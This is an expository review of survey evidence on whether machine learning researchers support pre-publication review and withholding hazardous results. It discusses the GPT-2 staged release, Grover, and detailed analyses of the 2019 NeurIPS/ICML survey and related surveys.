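# Survey evidence on machine learning researchers' support for withholding hazardous results

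## What can be withheld, and how researchers' views are measured

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, have long shared their work freely, publishing the paper, usually the code, and often the finished model. Some of that work could help people do harm. For example, people can use a program that writes convincing text to produce fake news, and attackers as well as defenders can use a program that finds flaws in software. Since 2019 the field has argued about whether to publish hazardous results in full. A hazardous result is a finding, method, dataset or model that others could foreseeably use to cause serious harm. Withholding a result means choosing not to publish some or all of it because of the harm it could enable.

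Several teams have surveyed researchers on these matters, but the answers are easy to overinterpret because a researcher can hold any one of several related views without the others. A researcher may approve of pre-publication review, a discussion of possible harms before publication that can change what is published, and still expect nearly every paper to appear in full. Another may want colleagues to withhold parts of some results. Others may think it wrong to build easily misused systems at all, or may want companies to restrict their most powerful models without restricting ordinary papers.

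### The parts of a publication

Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes a typical project. The researchers take a familiar way of building a model, change something, train the model, test it on standard tasks against similar models, and write up the comparison in a paper of about eight pages. By then they have a good deal more than a paper to share:

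- the idea, meaning what they tried and why it might work
- the detailed method, with enough particulars for a specialist to repeat it
- the results, mostly scores on the standard tasks
- the code that runs the training and the tests
- the training data
- the trained model, or weights: the learned numbers that make it work, which anyone who has them can run and modify

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks the parts of a project that can be withheld by how much they would enable an outsider to do. His scale runs from a bare idea through a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The less researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work. The order is debatable, since the weights of a model that is expensive to train save an outsider more than the code does. Sharing even the bare idea carries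 some risk, because a malicious reader may learn from it that something is worth trying.

Researchers can also withhold only part of their code or data. Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, suggests publishing code that trains a model on one processor but not code that scales up to hundreds, or releasing just enough data for others to check the results. A lab can also let people use a model over the internet without releasing the weights.

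In 2019, a team at the University of Washington initially withheld part of Grover, a model it built to generate fake news in order to study defences against it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the team published the research along with code for building the model and its dataset. The weights of the larger versions, the most directly usable part, went only to researchers who asked by email, until the team released them to everyone several months later.

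### The GPT-2 episode

The argument had begun a few months earlier, over a different choice of what to withhold. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word in a text and can produce several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose by repeating that step. OpenAI published the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), with a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Shevlane notes that the public code repository did contain some of what was needed for training, so the division between released and withheld material was slightly less clear than the announcement suggested.

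OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. Members of the lab later told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, because they expected more dangerous models to follow and wanted publication habits to start changing before those arrived.

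In May OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, which means publishing smaller or more restricted versions of a model first while watching for misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a model with 124 million parameters released in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Selected partners got access to larger versions before the public did. OpenAI released the full model, including its weights, in November. The accompanying post, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that OpenAI could not know of every threat. That finding does little to show whether the delay helped, because one would expect the same result if the model had been harmless all along.

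Many researchers disliked OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academics who work on language as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get publicity. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* lists François Chollet, the founder of the Keras software library, among those who called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, argued there that the policy hurt students and academics with the least access to resources and would do little to stop malicious people from copying the work. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI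 Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records a largely positive response among people in AI policy and criticism from many machine learning researchers.

Withholding as such was only one of several targets of the complaints about GPT-2, though the episode left the impression that machine learning researchers oppose restraint. Some researchers resented that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised how it had done so. Many critics thought GPT-2 was not dangerous, and they could still favour withholding something that is. People who post about a controversy are also self-selected. Shevlane's 42 interviews found considerable resistance too, but interviews like his are better suited to learning how people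 reason than to estimating how many reason that way.

### The case for openness and the case for restraint

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He separates destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argues that knowing about a virus protects nobody from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. His example is Photoshop, which became ubiquitous without wrecking society because people learned to doubt pictures. He adds that other scientists cannot check claims about a model they cannot examine. Howard, who was undecided about GPT-2, estimated that reproducing it would cost roughly $100,000, which would stop a small organisation but not a foreign government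 trying to disrupt an election. That cost later fell, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20 for a comparable model.

Shevlane and Dafoe give the best short case for restraint. They observe that advocates of openness had borrowed a rule from computer security, where publishing a flaw tends to help defenders. Publication helps there because the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Where no such patch exists, publication helps defenders much less and may help attackers just as much. Convincing fake video is an example because, as Partnership on AI notes, it exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to warn. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. They also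 reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway, and argue that each researcher should ask what decision the whole field should adopt. They consider only security, not the other benefits of open science.

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can make good use of what they learn. Zhang thinks public scepticism is an effective defence. If he is wrong about that for text, which people read in enormous quantities and mostly without checking, his argument for releasing GPT-2 is much weaker. Still, the two sides agree more on principle than their dispute suggested. Zhang would restrict easy access to sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, and he accepts a short delay before releasing the code for especially dangerous deceptive ones. A survey question about whether researchers are for or against openness would put him on one side and miss most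 of what he believes.

### How the surveys work

Nobody keeps a register of machine learning researchers, so survey teams usually start from the author lists of large conferences, especially NeurIPS and ICML. These lists are public and name people who do research, but they underrepresent people who build products and rarely publish. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limit of their 2019 survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. (Baobao Zhang, the lead author, is not the Zhang of the GPT-2 essay.) They emailed 3,030 authors in September and October 2019, while the full GPT-2 was still being withheld, and 524 completed at least part of the questionnaire, a response rate of 17 percent.

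With any sample, chance alone moves the result a little. The margin of error says by how much. If a share $p$ of $n$ respondents agrees with a statement, the usual 95 percent margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 524 people who split evenly, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. To keep the questionnaire short, Zhang and colleagues showed each person only some of the items in certain lists. When each respondent sees three items out of seven, about 225 people see each item, and the margin rises to between 6 and 7 points. Comparisons between groups are even less certain. With 100 academics and 100 company researchers, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

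The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the population, and with a response rate of 17 percent they may not be. If people who answer hold different views from people who don't, the resulting error, called nonresponse bias, can be much larger than the margin of error. Suppose 70 percent of respondents agree with a statement, but only 45 percent of the 83 percent who didn't respond would have. The true figure is then about 49 percent, which is not a majority. More respondents would not reduce the bias if the same kinds of people kept declining.

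Survey teams can check whether people who reply differ from those who don't. Zhang and colleagues gathered public information on their respondents and on 446 randomly chosen people who had not replied. The two groups were similar in gender and region. Respondents were more likely to be academics (80 percent, against 68 percent of nonrespondents) and doctoral students. Their average h-index, which reflects both publications and citations, was lower, at 14 against 20. The team saw no worrying degree of bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check did not compare the two groups' opinions. Two professors with identical records may differ in how much they care about the ethics of publishing, and the one who cares more has more reason to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it.

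Most of the questions use agreement scales, which run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Reports often combine strong and mild agreement, so a headline majority can consist largely of people who agree only somewhat. Whether the scale has a neutral option also matters. Zhang and colleagues offered one when they asked about military research but not when they asked about pre-publication review, so respondents to that question had to lean one way or choose "I don't know".

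Wording can matter as much as any of this. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, and a reasonable-sounding definition makes agreement easier. Definitions also change between surveys. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much priority AI safety research should have, and defined it as work aimed primarily at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues defined it as research that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which includes a lot of ordinary engineering. Zhang and colleagues point out that any difference between the two sets of answers could come from a change in researchers' views or from the change in definition.

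Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2022 and 2023 as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Two other surveys cover some of what the conference surveys leave out. The NLP Community Metasurvey, by Julian Michael and colleagues, polled researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked experts about a list of possible safety practices. They picked the experts by hand, so a margin of error means little for their figures.

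| Survey | Fieldwork | People asked | Respondents | Attitude measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | Priority of AI safety research |
| Zhang and colleagues (the 2019 survey) | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | Pre-publication review; how openly to share each part of a result |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Natural language processing researchers | 480, of whom 327 in the target group of recent authors | Whether building easily misused systems is unethical |
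| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | Priority of AI safety research |
| Schuett and colleagues | 2023 | Experts from AI labs, universities and civil society | 51 | Safety practices for labs that build powerful models, including review and limits on release |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2023 | Authors at six leading publication venues | 2,778 | Priority of AI safety research |

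## Support for reviewing research before publication

The best evidence of machine learning researchers' views on pre-publication review is a single question in the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. About 60 percent of respondents to that question agreed that research institutions should practise such review, and about 34 percent disagreed. Most of the support was mild, and the figure's value as evidence depends on the wording of the question and the mix of people who answered it.

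### The design of the 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran the survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019. To make their sample comparable with that of the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, they recruited from the same two conferences, the largest general ones in the field. Most of the researchers they emailed had a paper at the 2018 meetings, and the rest had published at the 2015 meetings and taken part in the 2016 survey. They contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17 percent) replied. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card, which may have attracted some people with no special interest in the ethics of AI.

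Besides publication, the questionnaire covered military work, trust in companies and governments, when AI would reach various milestones, and where respondents might move for work. The team reported the results in several papers, which count the sample differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives a response rate of 20 percent, from 524 responses out of 2,652 authors. It leaves the people from the 2016 survey out of that total and reports 84 responses from them separately, so it is unclear whether the 524 include those 84 people, but this makes little difference to the review question.

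The team registered its analysis plan in advance. It published breakdowns of the answers but not the individual answers, because the population is small enough that someone might identify respondents. Outsiders therefore cannot check, for instance, whether the people who rejected review also wanted authors to share everything.

### The question and the answers

Respondents first read a definition of pre-publication review. It applied to work with "some chance of adverse impacts", and it meant having a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publishing that work. The discussion had to be:

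- informed, meaning that the lead and senior authors take part
- substantive, meaning that it lasts at least an hour
- serious, meaning that it can lead to real decisions, such as not publishing parts of the research

The survey then asked whether machine learning research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise this kind of review. It told respondents to consider the resources required, such as researchers' time. The article's supplement gives the counts.

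| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20.4% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39.4% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19.3% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14.5% |
| I don't know | 24 | 6.4% |
| Total | 373 | 100% |

In all, 223 people agreed (59.8 percent) and 126 disagreed (33.8 percent). The article's own figure is 59 percent, apparently because the team added the rounded shares of 20 and 39. The margin of error is

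$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.598 \times 0.402}{373}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5 percentage points. If the 373 were a random sample of authors, support among all authors would probably lie between 55 and 65 percent, so chance alone would not explain the majority. Among the 349 people who gave an opinion, 64 percent agreed. That second figure is useful for seeing how opinion splits, but it shouldn't replace the first, since someone who doesn't know whether institutions should review research is not a supporter of review.

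Among supporters, 34 percent agreed strongly and the rest agreed somewhat. Opponents held their view a little more firmly, with 43 percent disagreeing strongly. Zhang and colleagues score the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average among people with an opinion is 0.34, about a third of the way from the midpoint to "somewhat agree".

The abstract of the 2021 article is more emphatic than these numbers justify. Zhang and colleagues write that a "strong majority" favours both prioritising AI safety research and having institutions conduct pre-publication review. The result for safety research is clearly stronger, since 68 percent wanted it to have more priority than today even though they could have chosen "about the same". In an extended abstract for IJCAI, another large AI conference, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept "strong majority" for safety research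 but wrote only "a majority" for review, which describes the same data better.

### Why 373 people answered and not 524

The article does not explain why 151 respondents are missing from the review question, and other questions are missing respondents too. The table below follows the appendix's question order, which seems to be the order in which respondents saw the questions. The figures for safety research and military work are calculated here from the article's percentages and counts.

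| Topic | People |
|---|---|
| Importance of various AI governance problems | 430 |
| AI safety research | 284 |
| Military uses of AI | 438 |
| Google's withdrawal from a military project | 453 |
| Pre-publication review | 373 |

Respondents could skip questions, and many did. The forecasting paper by Zhang and colleagues excluded 214 people because they left the forecasting questions blank. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which covers the migration questions, had no country of residence for 72 people.

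Skipping does not explain the missing answers to the review question, because the supplement records no blanks for it. On the question about Google, 23 of the 453 people left a blank. The survey also asked how openly authors should share three parts of a result, and received 1,119 ratings, exactly three for each of 373 people. It looks as if only 373 people saw the publication questions.

Some of the others presumably gave up, since these questions came late in the questionnaire. But fewer people answered about safety research than about the military topics that came after it, so some respondents must have missed whole blocks of questions for another reason.

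The most likely reason is a technical error that Zhang and colleagues report in the forecasting paper. The error left some questions out of the questionnaires for part of the sample. The team sent out a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. The paper does not list the missing questions, so it is unclear whether the one on review was among them. If it was, some of the 373 answers could date from March 2020 rather than the previous autumn.

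How far to trust the result depends on why people didn't finish the survey. A technical error would remove people more or less regardless of their opinions, which makes the result somewhat less precise but introduces little bias. If people quit because questions about ethics and governance bored them, those who stayed may be more favourable to review than those who left.

### What respondents were agreeing to

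The definition sets a low threshold for review. Almost any research has some chance of adverse impacts, so respondents who read that phrase literally were judging a proposal to hold an hour's meeting about nearly every paper. Others may have pictured a few alarming cases a year. Some of the 126 people who disagreed may have objected only to the breadth of the rule, not to reviewing dangerous work. To the extent that they did, the question understates support for reviewing hazardous results.

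The procedure is undemanding, which probably raised agreement. Only the lead and senior authors have to take part, so it requires no outside reviewer, and nobody has a veto. Three co-authors who talked for an hour and were willing to leave something out would satisfy the definition. The definition also covers both norms and policies, and a researcher who would welcome a norm might well resist a compulsory policy.

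For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement of their work's impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a form of pre-publication review. Their survey question, however, described a discussion among authors, while the NeurIPS process involved outsiders and allowed the conference to reject a paper. Respondents' approval of the discussion therefore doesn't mean they would approve of the NeurIPS process.

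The definition also includes "ethical implications", which cover far more than the danger that someone will misuse a result. Respondents might have been thinking of biased datasets or loss of privacy, and another part of the survey suggests that many were. Asked how important it was to manage various problems over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3, respondents rated fairness in criminal justice highest, with an average of 2.59. Fake and harmful content online averaged 2.47 and cyberattacks 2.40. The differences are small, but they give no reason to think that respondents had mainly misuse in mind when they read about adverse impacts. A question only about security might have produced a higher or lower figure.

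Respondents judged what institutions should do, and the survey did not ask whether they would submit their own next paper to prepublication review. It did ask about personal conduct in military research. Of the 306 people who answered about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select a target and fire without further human input, 225 opposed other researchers working on them. When asked what they would do if their own organisation took up such work, three quarters of these opponents said they would avoid the project, and 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. So even on a subject that provoked strong feelings, many opponents would not have gone as far as resigning or threatening to. The survey has no comparable data on review, where feelings were milder and a researcher might face a delayed paper or a rival publishing first, though the question mentioned only time as a drawback.

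The lack of a neutral option may also have inflated the majority. If 37 of the 147 people who agreed somewhat, or one in four, had chosen a neutral answer instead, supporters would no longer have been a majority. Responses to the question about Google suggest that a shift this large is possible. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used software to analyse images for military operations. Support for that decision was 59 percent, almost the same as support for review, but 23 percent chose the neutral answer and only 9 percent were opposed. The subjects are too different for a close comparison, and neutral answers on review would have come from mild opponents as well as mild supporters. Still, the 60 percent for review probably includes some people who were nearly indifferent.

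The Maven question included a box where people could explain their answer, but the review question did not, so readers cannot distinguish respondents who thought review would be useless from those who thought it would amount to censorship or those who lacked the time for it.

### Interest in AI safety

Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety research were more likely to support review, and so were those who wanted safety research to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues tested this using linear regression on responses from 257 people, with support for review again scored from −2 to 2. Each one-point increase in familiarity, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.15 points more support, and each one-point increase in priority, also on a five-point scale, with about 0.25 points more. These estimates changed little when the team included both measures in one model,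 so each seems to be related to support for review independently of the other. Both relationships remained statistically significant after a correction for running several tests.

Familiarity and priority are both fairly weakly related to support for review. Someone at the top of the familiarity scale would score about 0.6 points higher on support than someone at the bottom, which is less than the gap between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Together, the two account for about 4 percent of the variation in support, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Researchers with similar views on safety therefore disagree about review nearly as much as researchers in general do.

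The results also do not show why these relationships exist. Learning about safety research may make people more alert to what their own work could do. Or people who already worry about the effects of technology may both read about safety and favor review. For priority, a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes could also have raised both answers. That habit would less easily explain the result for familiarity, since that question was about what people knew.

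### How much nonresponse could change the majority

The margin of error leaves out the 83 percent of authors who did not reply. Let $r$ be the response rate, $p$ the share of respondents who support review and $q$ the share of nonrespondents who would. Support among everyone the team contacted is then

$$rp + (1-r)q$$

Setting this equal to one half gives the level of support among nonrespondents at which the majority disappears:

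$$q = \frac{0.5 - rp}{1-r} = \frac{0.5 - 0.17 \times 0.60}{0.83} \approx 0.48$$

If fewer than about 48 percent of nonrespondents support review, most of the field does not support it. Using the 20 percent response rate from the forecasting paper changes this threshold by less than half a percentage point. Counting only the 373 people who answered this question gives a response rate of 12 percent and a threshold of about 49 percent.

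Without any assumption about the nonrespondents, the survey shows only that overall support was between 10 percent, if none of them supported review, and 93 percent, if all of them did. Any narrower estimate depends on a judgement about how much respondents and nonrespondents are likely to differ. Overall support would remain above 50 percent as long as support among nonrespondents was no more than about 12 points lower than among respondents.

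The known differences between the groups are probably too small to produce a gap like that. For example, the share of academics was 12 points higher among respondents. Even if academics were 20 points more favourable to review than everyone else, a large difference, correcting for their overrepresentation would lower overall support by only about 2 points.

Greater interest in safety among the people who replied could matter more, since that interest goes with support for review. If nonrespondents were a full step lower on both the familiarity and priority scales, the regression would predict their support to be 0.40 points lower. The 257 people in the regression averaged 0.40 points above the midpoint, so nonrespondents would average at the midpoint, with opinion roughly balanced. But a full step is a large difference, since the average respondent wanted safety research to have "more" priority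 than today and the average nonrespondent would have to want "about the same". A difference in interest in safety could narrow the majority, but it would have to be very large to remove it by itself.

People's views on research ethics may still have affected who replied, which the team's check could not detect. But the questionnaire also covered many other subjects and offered a fair chance of a gift card at the end, which gave people other reasons to reply. A majority of NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 probably supported review before publication, though that majority could easily have been smaller than 60 percent.

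### The absence of a repeat

No later survey appears to have put this question to machine learning researchers. The nearest is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, in which 98 percent agreed that labs trying to build very capable general AI should review research internally before publishing it, but the respondents were 51 hand-picked experts judging a few companies. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports researchers' views on a different publishing question, whether conferences should make public the reviews they collect and the papers they reject. Conference peer review mainly assesses whether a paper is good enough to publish, so these views reveal little about whether researchers think authors should stop to consider possible harm.

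The 2019 result measures opinion at a single moment, before most researchers had used a capable language model. Zhang and colleagues noted that publication norms were still changing and suggested surveying the same people over time. This is difficult. When they tried it for the forecasting questions, 84 of the 352 people who had answered in 2016 replied three years later. At that rate, a follow-up of the 373 people who answered the review question would get about 90 replies. A new sample would be easier to get, and with another 373 respondents, a survey team could distinguish a change of about 7 points or more from chance.

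## Which parts of a result researchers think must be shared

Immediately after the question on review, Zhang and colleagues asked the same 373 people how openly researchers should share each part of a project. Respondents wanted researchers to publish their methods and results nearly always, but were less insistent about code, training data and trained models. This difference doesn't necessarily reflect support for withholding hazardous results, because the question didn't mention harm and researchers have many other reasons to keep code and data to themselves.

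### The seven parts and their scores

Zhang and colleagues listed seven parts and showed each respondent three of them at random, so between 143 and 174 people rated each part. Respondents chose one of six answers, which the team scored from 0 to 5:

- 5: authors must share it every time
- 4: authors need "a very strong reason not to share" it
- 3: sharing is something to encourage
- 2: sharing is preferable but not paramount
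- 1: the choice belongs entirely to the authors
- 0: it doesn't matter

The percentages below come from a chart in the published article by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, which leaves out algorithms.

| Part of the project | People | Mean score | Must share every time | Need a very strong reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 172 | 4.81 | 84% | 11% |
| Results | 174 | 4.63 | 74% | 19% |
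| Detailed description of methods | 161 | 4.52 | 66% | 21% |
| Algorithms | 153 | 4.30 | – | – |
| Code | 143 | 3.74 | 27% | 31% |
| Training data | 173 | 3.54 | 16% | 40% |
| Trained model | 143 | 3.46 | 22% | 31% |

The largest drop, 0.56 points, is between algorithms and code. Algorithms and the items rated above them normally appear in the paper itself, while authors have to prepare and upload code, training data and trained models separately. The differences among these last three are small. The gap between training data and trained models could easily be due to chance, and the gap between code and trained models is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

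The article's text gives 22 percent, for trained models, as the lowest share of respondents who would allow no exceptions to sharing, but its chart shows 16 percent for training data. Trained models still have the lowest mean rating because opinion about them is more divided. About 20 percent of respondents gave them one of the three lowest answers, against 14 percent for training data.

Even for trained models, about 53 percent of respondents chose one of the two answers most in favor of sharing, with a margin of error of 8 points. Only 9 percent said that sharing should be left entirely to the authors or that it didn't matter.

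### Why a low score is not a vote for withholding

The parts that respondents were least insistent about sharing are roughly the ones that Hagendorff ranks as most useful to an outsider. Concern about misuse could explain this, but so could other reasons: these parts also take the most work to share, are the most likely to contain private information, and are often worth the most to a company. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these reasons influenced respondents.

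An older survey gives some idea of researchers' usual reasons. Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, surveyed academics at American universities who had registered for NeurIPS, then called NIPS, and 134 of 593 replied. She gave them a list of considerations and asked which of them made them more or less likely to share the code and data behind their latest conference paper. These were the main reasons against sharing:

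| Reason | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to clean up and document the material | 78% | 56% |
| Dealing with users' questions | 52% | 34% |
| Possible use without citation | 45% | 44% |
| Legal barriers, such as copyright | 34% | 41% |
| Advantage to competitors | 32% | 34% |
| Possible loss of future publications | 31% | 36% |

Thirty-nine percent of respondents also cited the time needed to check privacy and other administrative matters as a reason not to share data, and 40 percent cited patents and other intellectual property constraints as a reason not to share code. One respondent told Stodden that not wanting to clean up, document and support code outweighed every other consideration.

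Misuse is not on Stodden's list, so her survey could not have measured how many people worried about it. But she compiled the list from interviews, a pilot survey and earlier research on why scientists share, which suggests that misuse was not a prominent concern at the time. Her respondents answered a decade before GPT-2, when a typical NeurIPS paper was much less useful to a malicious reader. Some respondents in 2019 surely had misuse in mind, but the ordinary reasons for not sharing still applied, and they are enough to explain why code and data scored lower than methods.

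*Position* (2026), a paper on how to make machine learning results easier to check, counted how many accepted papers at five leading conferences came with public code. After several years of increases, the share fell at all five in 2025, while the share of papers with public weights fell less sharply. The count cannot show whether the missing code was dangerous, commercially valuable or just untidy.

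The answer scale is also limited because none of its six answers favours withholding. The lowest answers are indifference and leaving the choice to authors. A respondent who thought that authors should never release certain models could not say so, and might have chosen 1, 2 or even 4, depending on how they felt about all the other models.

Someone who supports withholding hazardous results could still choose the fourth answer, which strongly supports openness as a default but lets authors depart from it if they give a good enough reason. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) proposes a similar rule. Its team tried to reproduce published AI research and succeeded with 86 percent of the studies that shared both code and data, but only 33 percent of those that shared data alone. The paper recommends that authors share both by default and justify any exception, and suggests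 that venues might reject work whose authors have poor reasons for not sharing. The paper is about reproducibility, but a serious danger to the public would be an obvious candidate for a good reason. Zhang and colleagues did not ask respondents which reasons they would accept.

Taken literally, only the top answer rules out exceptions, so more than three quarters of respondents gave an answer about trained models that is compatible with withholding a hazardous one. This is weak evidence that they support withholding, since many of them may never have considered the possibility and might oppose it if someone raised it. Respondents who chose the top answer may also have meant "every time" to cover only ordinary papers, which are probably what people think of when they read a general question about research. But respondents had just read a definition of pre-publication review that gave not publishing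 parts of the research as one possible outcome, and 84 percent still said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods.

### Safety attitudes and openness

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether views on sharing are associated with attitudes to AI safety, as support for review is. They averaged each person's three sharing answers and ran the same kind of regression as before, this time on 256 people. Sharing scores were 0.04 points lower (margin of error 0.06) for each one-point increase in familiarity with safety research, and 0.02 points higher (margin of error 0.08) for each one-point increase in the priority a person gave to it. Neither result is distinguishable from zero.

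People who gave safety a higher priority favoured review more, but there is no sign that they favoured sharing less. This is the most informative statistical result in the survey's questions on publication, because it suggests that supporting review is not just another way of opposing openness. The result for familiarity is less clear. By a rough calculation that allows for how much answers varied on each question, familiarity could still be linked to less support for sharing about as strongly as it is to more support for review.

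Averaging the answers weakens the test in two ways. First, a person's score depends partly on which parts they saw. Someone who saw the two descriptions of methods and the results would typically average 4.65, and someone who saw code, data and a trained model would average 3.58, even if the two agreed about everything. This adds noise, which makes a real link harder to detect.

Second, averaging can hide a link that exists for only one part of a project. Suppose that researchers who give safety a higher priority are more cautious about trained models and about nothing else, so that each extra point of priority lowers their rating of models by 0.3 points. Models are one of seven parts, so the expected fall in the average is

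$$\frac{0.3}{7} \approx 0.04$$

which is small enough to be consistent with the survey's estimate. Caution about releasing weights combined with openness about everything else is a plausible position for someone worried about misuse, and this regression could easily have missed it. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a separate regression for trained models.

The overall percentages give firmer evidence that people can favour both openness and review. Each respondent saw a random selection of parts, so the 84 percent who would always require a high-level description of methods should be accurate for all 373 respondents to within about 5 points. About 40 percent did not support review. Even if all of them were among the 84 percent, about 44 percent of respondents must have wanted both review and unconditional sharing of that description. The true overlap is probably larger. The article reports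 no direct comparison of individuals' answers on review and sharing, so the extent of the overlap for riskier parts is unknown.

A researcher can consistently believe that authors must always describe their methods and that they should meet to discuss harm before publishing. Someone who approved of the Grover team's decision to initially restrict only the larger models' weights, for example, could hold both views. Support for openness and support for review are therefore better treated as separate attitudes than as opposite ends of one scale. They conflict only when a review concludes that authors should withhold something a researcher thinks they must always share.

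### Openness in peer review

Researchers also use the word "openness" for the separate question of how much of the peer review process a conference should reveal. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* reports a survey on this by a team at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The organisers of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, emailed the questionnaire to its 2025 authors, reviewers and organisers. Between 26 August and 7 September 2025, 2,385 people completed it. The team estimates that about 11 percent of reviewers and 6 percent of authors responded. Because the survey offered no payment, people with strong opinions about peer review may be overrepresented.

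The team asked respondents to choose among three policies. Under a closed policy, the public sees only the accepted papers. Under a partially open policy, like that of NeurIPS, the conference also publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and researchers whose papers were rejected can choose to release the reviews they received. Under a fully open policy, like that of ICLR, every submission and every review becomes public, and rejected papers stay online. Reviewers remain anonymous under all three.

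Most respondents wanted some openness, but not full openness. For reviews, 56 percent preferred the partially open policy and 33 percent the fully open one. Forty-five percent would allow public comments only after the conference had made its decisions, and 38 percent would allow them from submission onwards. Only 27 percent wanted conferences to release all rejected papers. Respondents worried most that reviewers at the next conference would hold an earlier rejection against a paper. About 42 percent ranked this as the most important effect of a fully open policy, ahead of fairer decisions and better reviews. Twenty-eight percent of authors said they sometimes avoided submitting to fully open conferences.

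Support for full openness looks much lower than in 2013, when about 80 percent of the ICLR participants surveyed by David Soergel and colleagues said they would advocate similar fully open policies if they helped to organise a conference. But that survey did not offer a partially open option, which many people might have preferred then too. Other questions are easier to compare. The share who thought open reviewing made decisions fairer fell from about 75 percent to 57 percent, and the share of authors who said outside comments had helped them improve a paper fell from about 60 percent to 30 percent. Some of this may reflect a change in who took part, since people who joined a young conference with unusual rules were probably keener on those rules than the much larger group in 2025.

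None of these figures measures willingness to publish hazardous results. Accepted papers become public under all three policies, so a respondent could choose any of them and still think authors should leave a dangerous model out of the paper. But if a conference rejected a paper because it was dangerous, a fully open policy would keep the paper online, possibly next to a reviewer's explanation of how someone could misuse it. The team did not ask about that case, and respondents' most common objection to releasing rejected papers concerned the authors' chances of publishing them elsewhere.

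## Views on building systems that are easy to misuse

Some researchers think that certain systems should not be built at all. This view is independent of whether they support withholding systems that already exist. For example, a supporter of withholding could approve of the whole Grover project, while someone who thinks it wrong to build a fake-news generator would object however carefully the team released it. A researcher who avoids dangerous projects may also have nothing to withhold, and may want everyone to publish everything.

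Three surveys of people who work on language technology are relevant to the decision to build systems that are easy to misuse. All three relied on volunteers, and two had fewer than 50 respondents.

### Building and releasing in one question

The largest of the three is the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, about 5 percent of its 6,323 members. The published results cover only these 327. The team advertised on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list, and with flyers and stickers at a conference. It also emailed 568 prolific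 authors personally and gave $10 to charity for each response.

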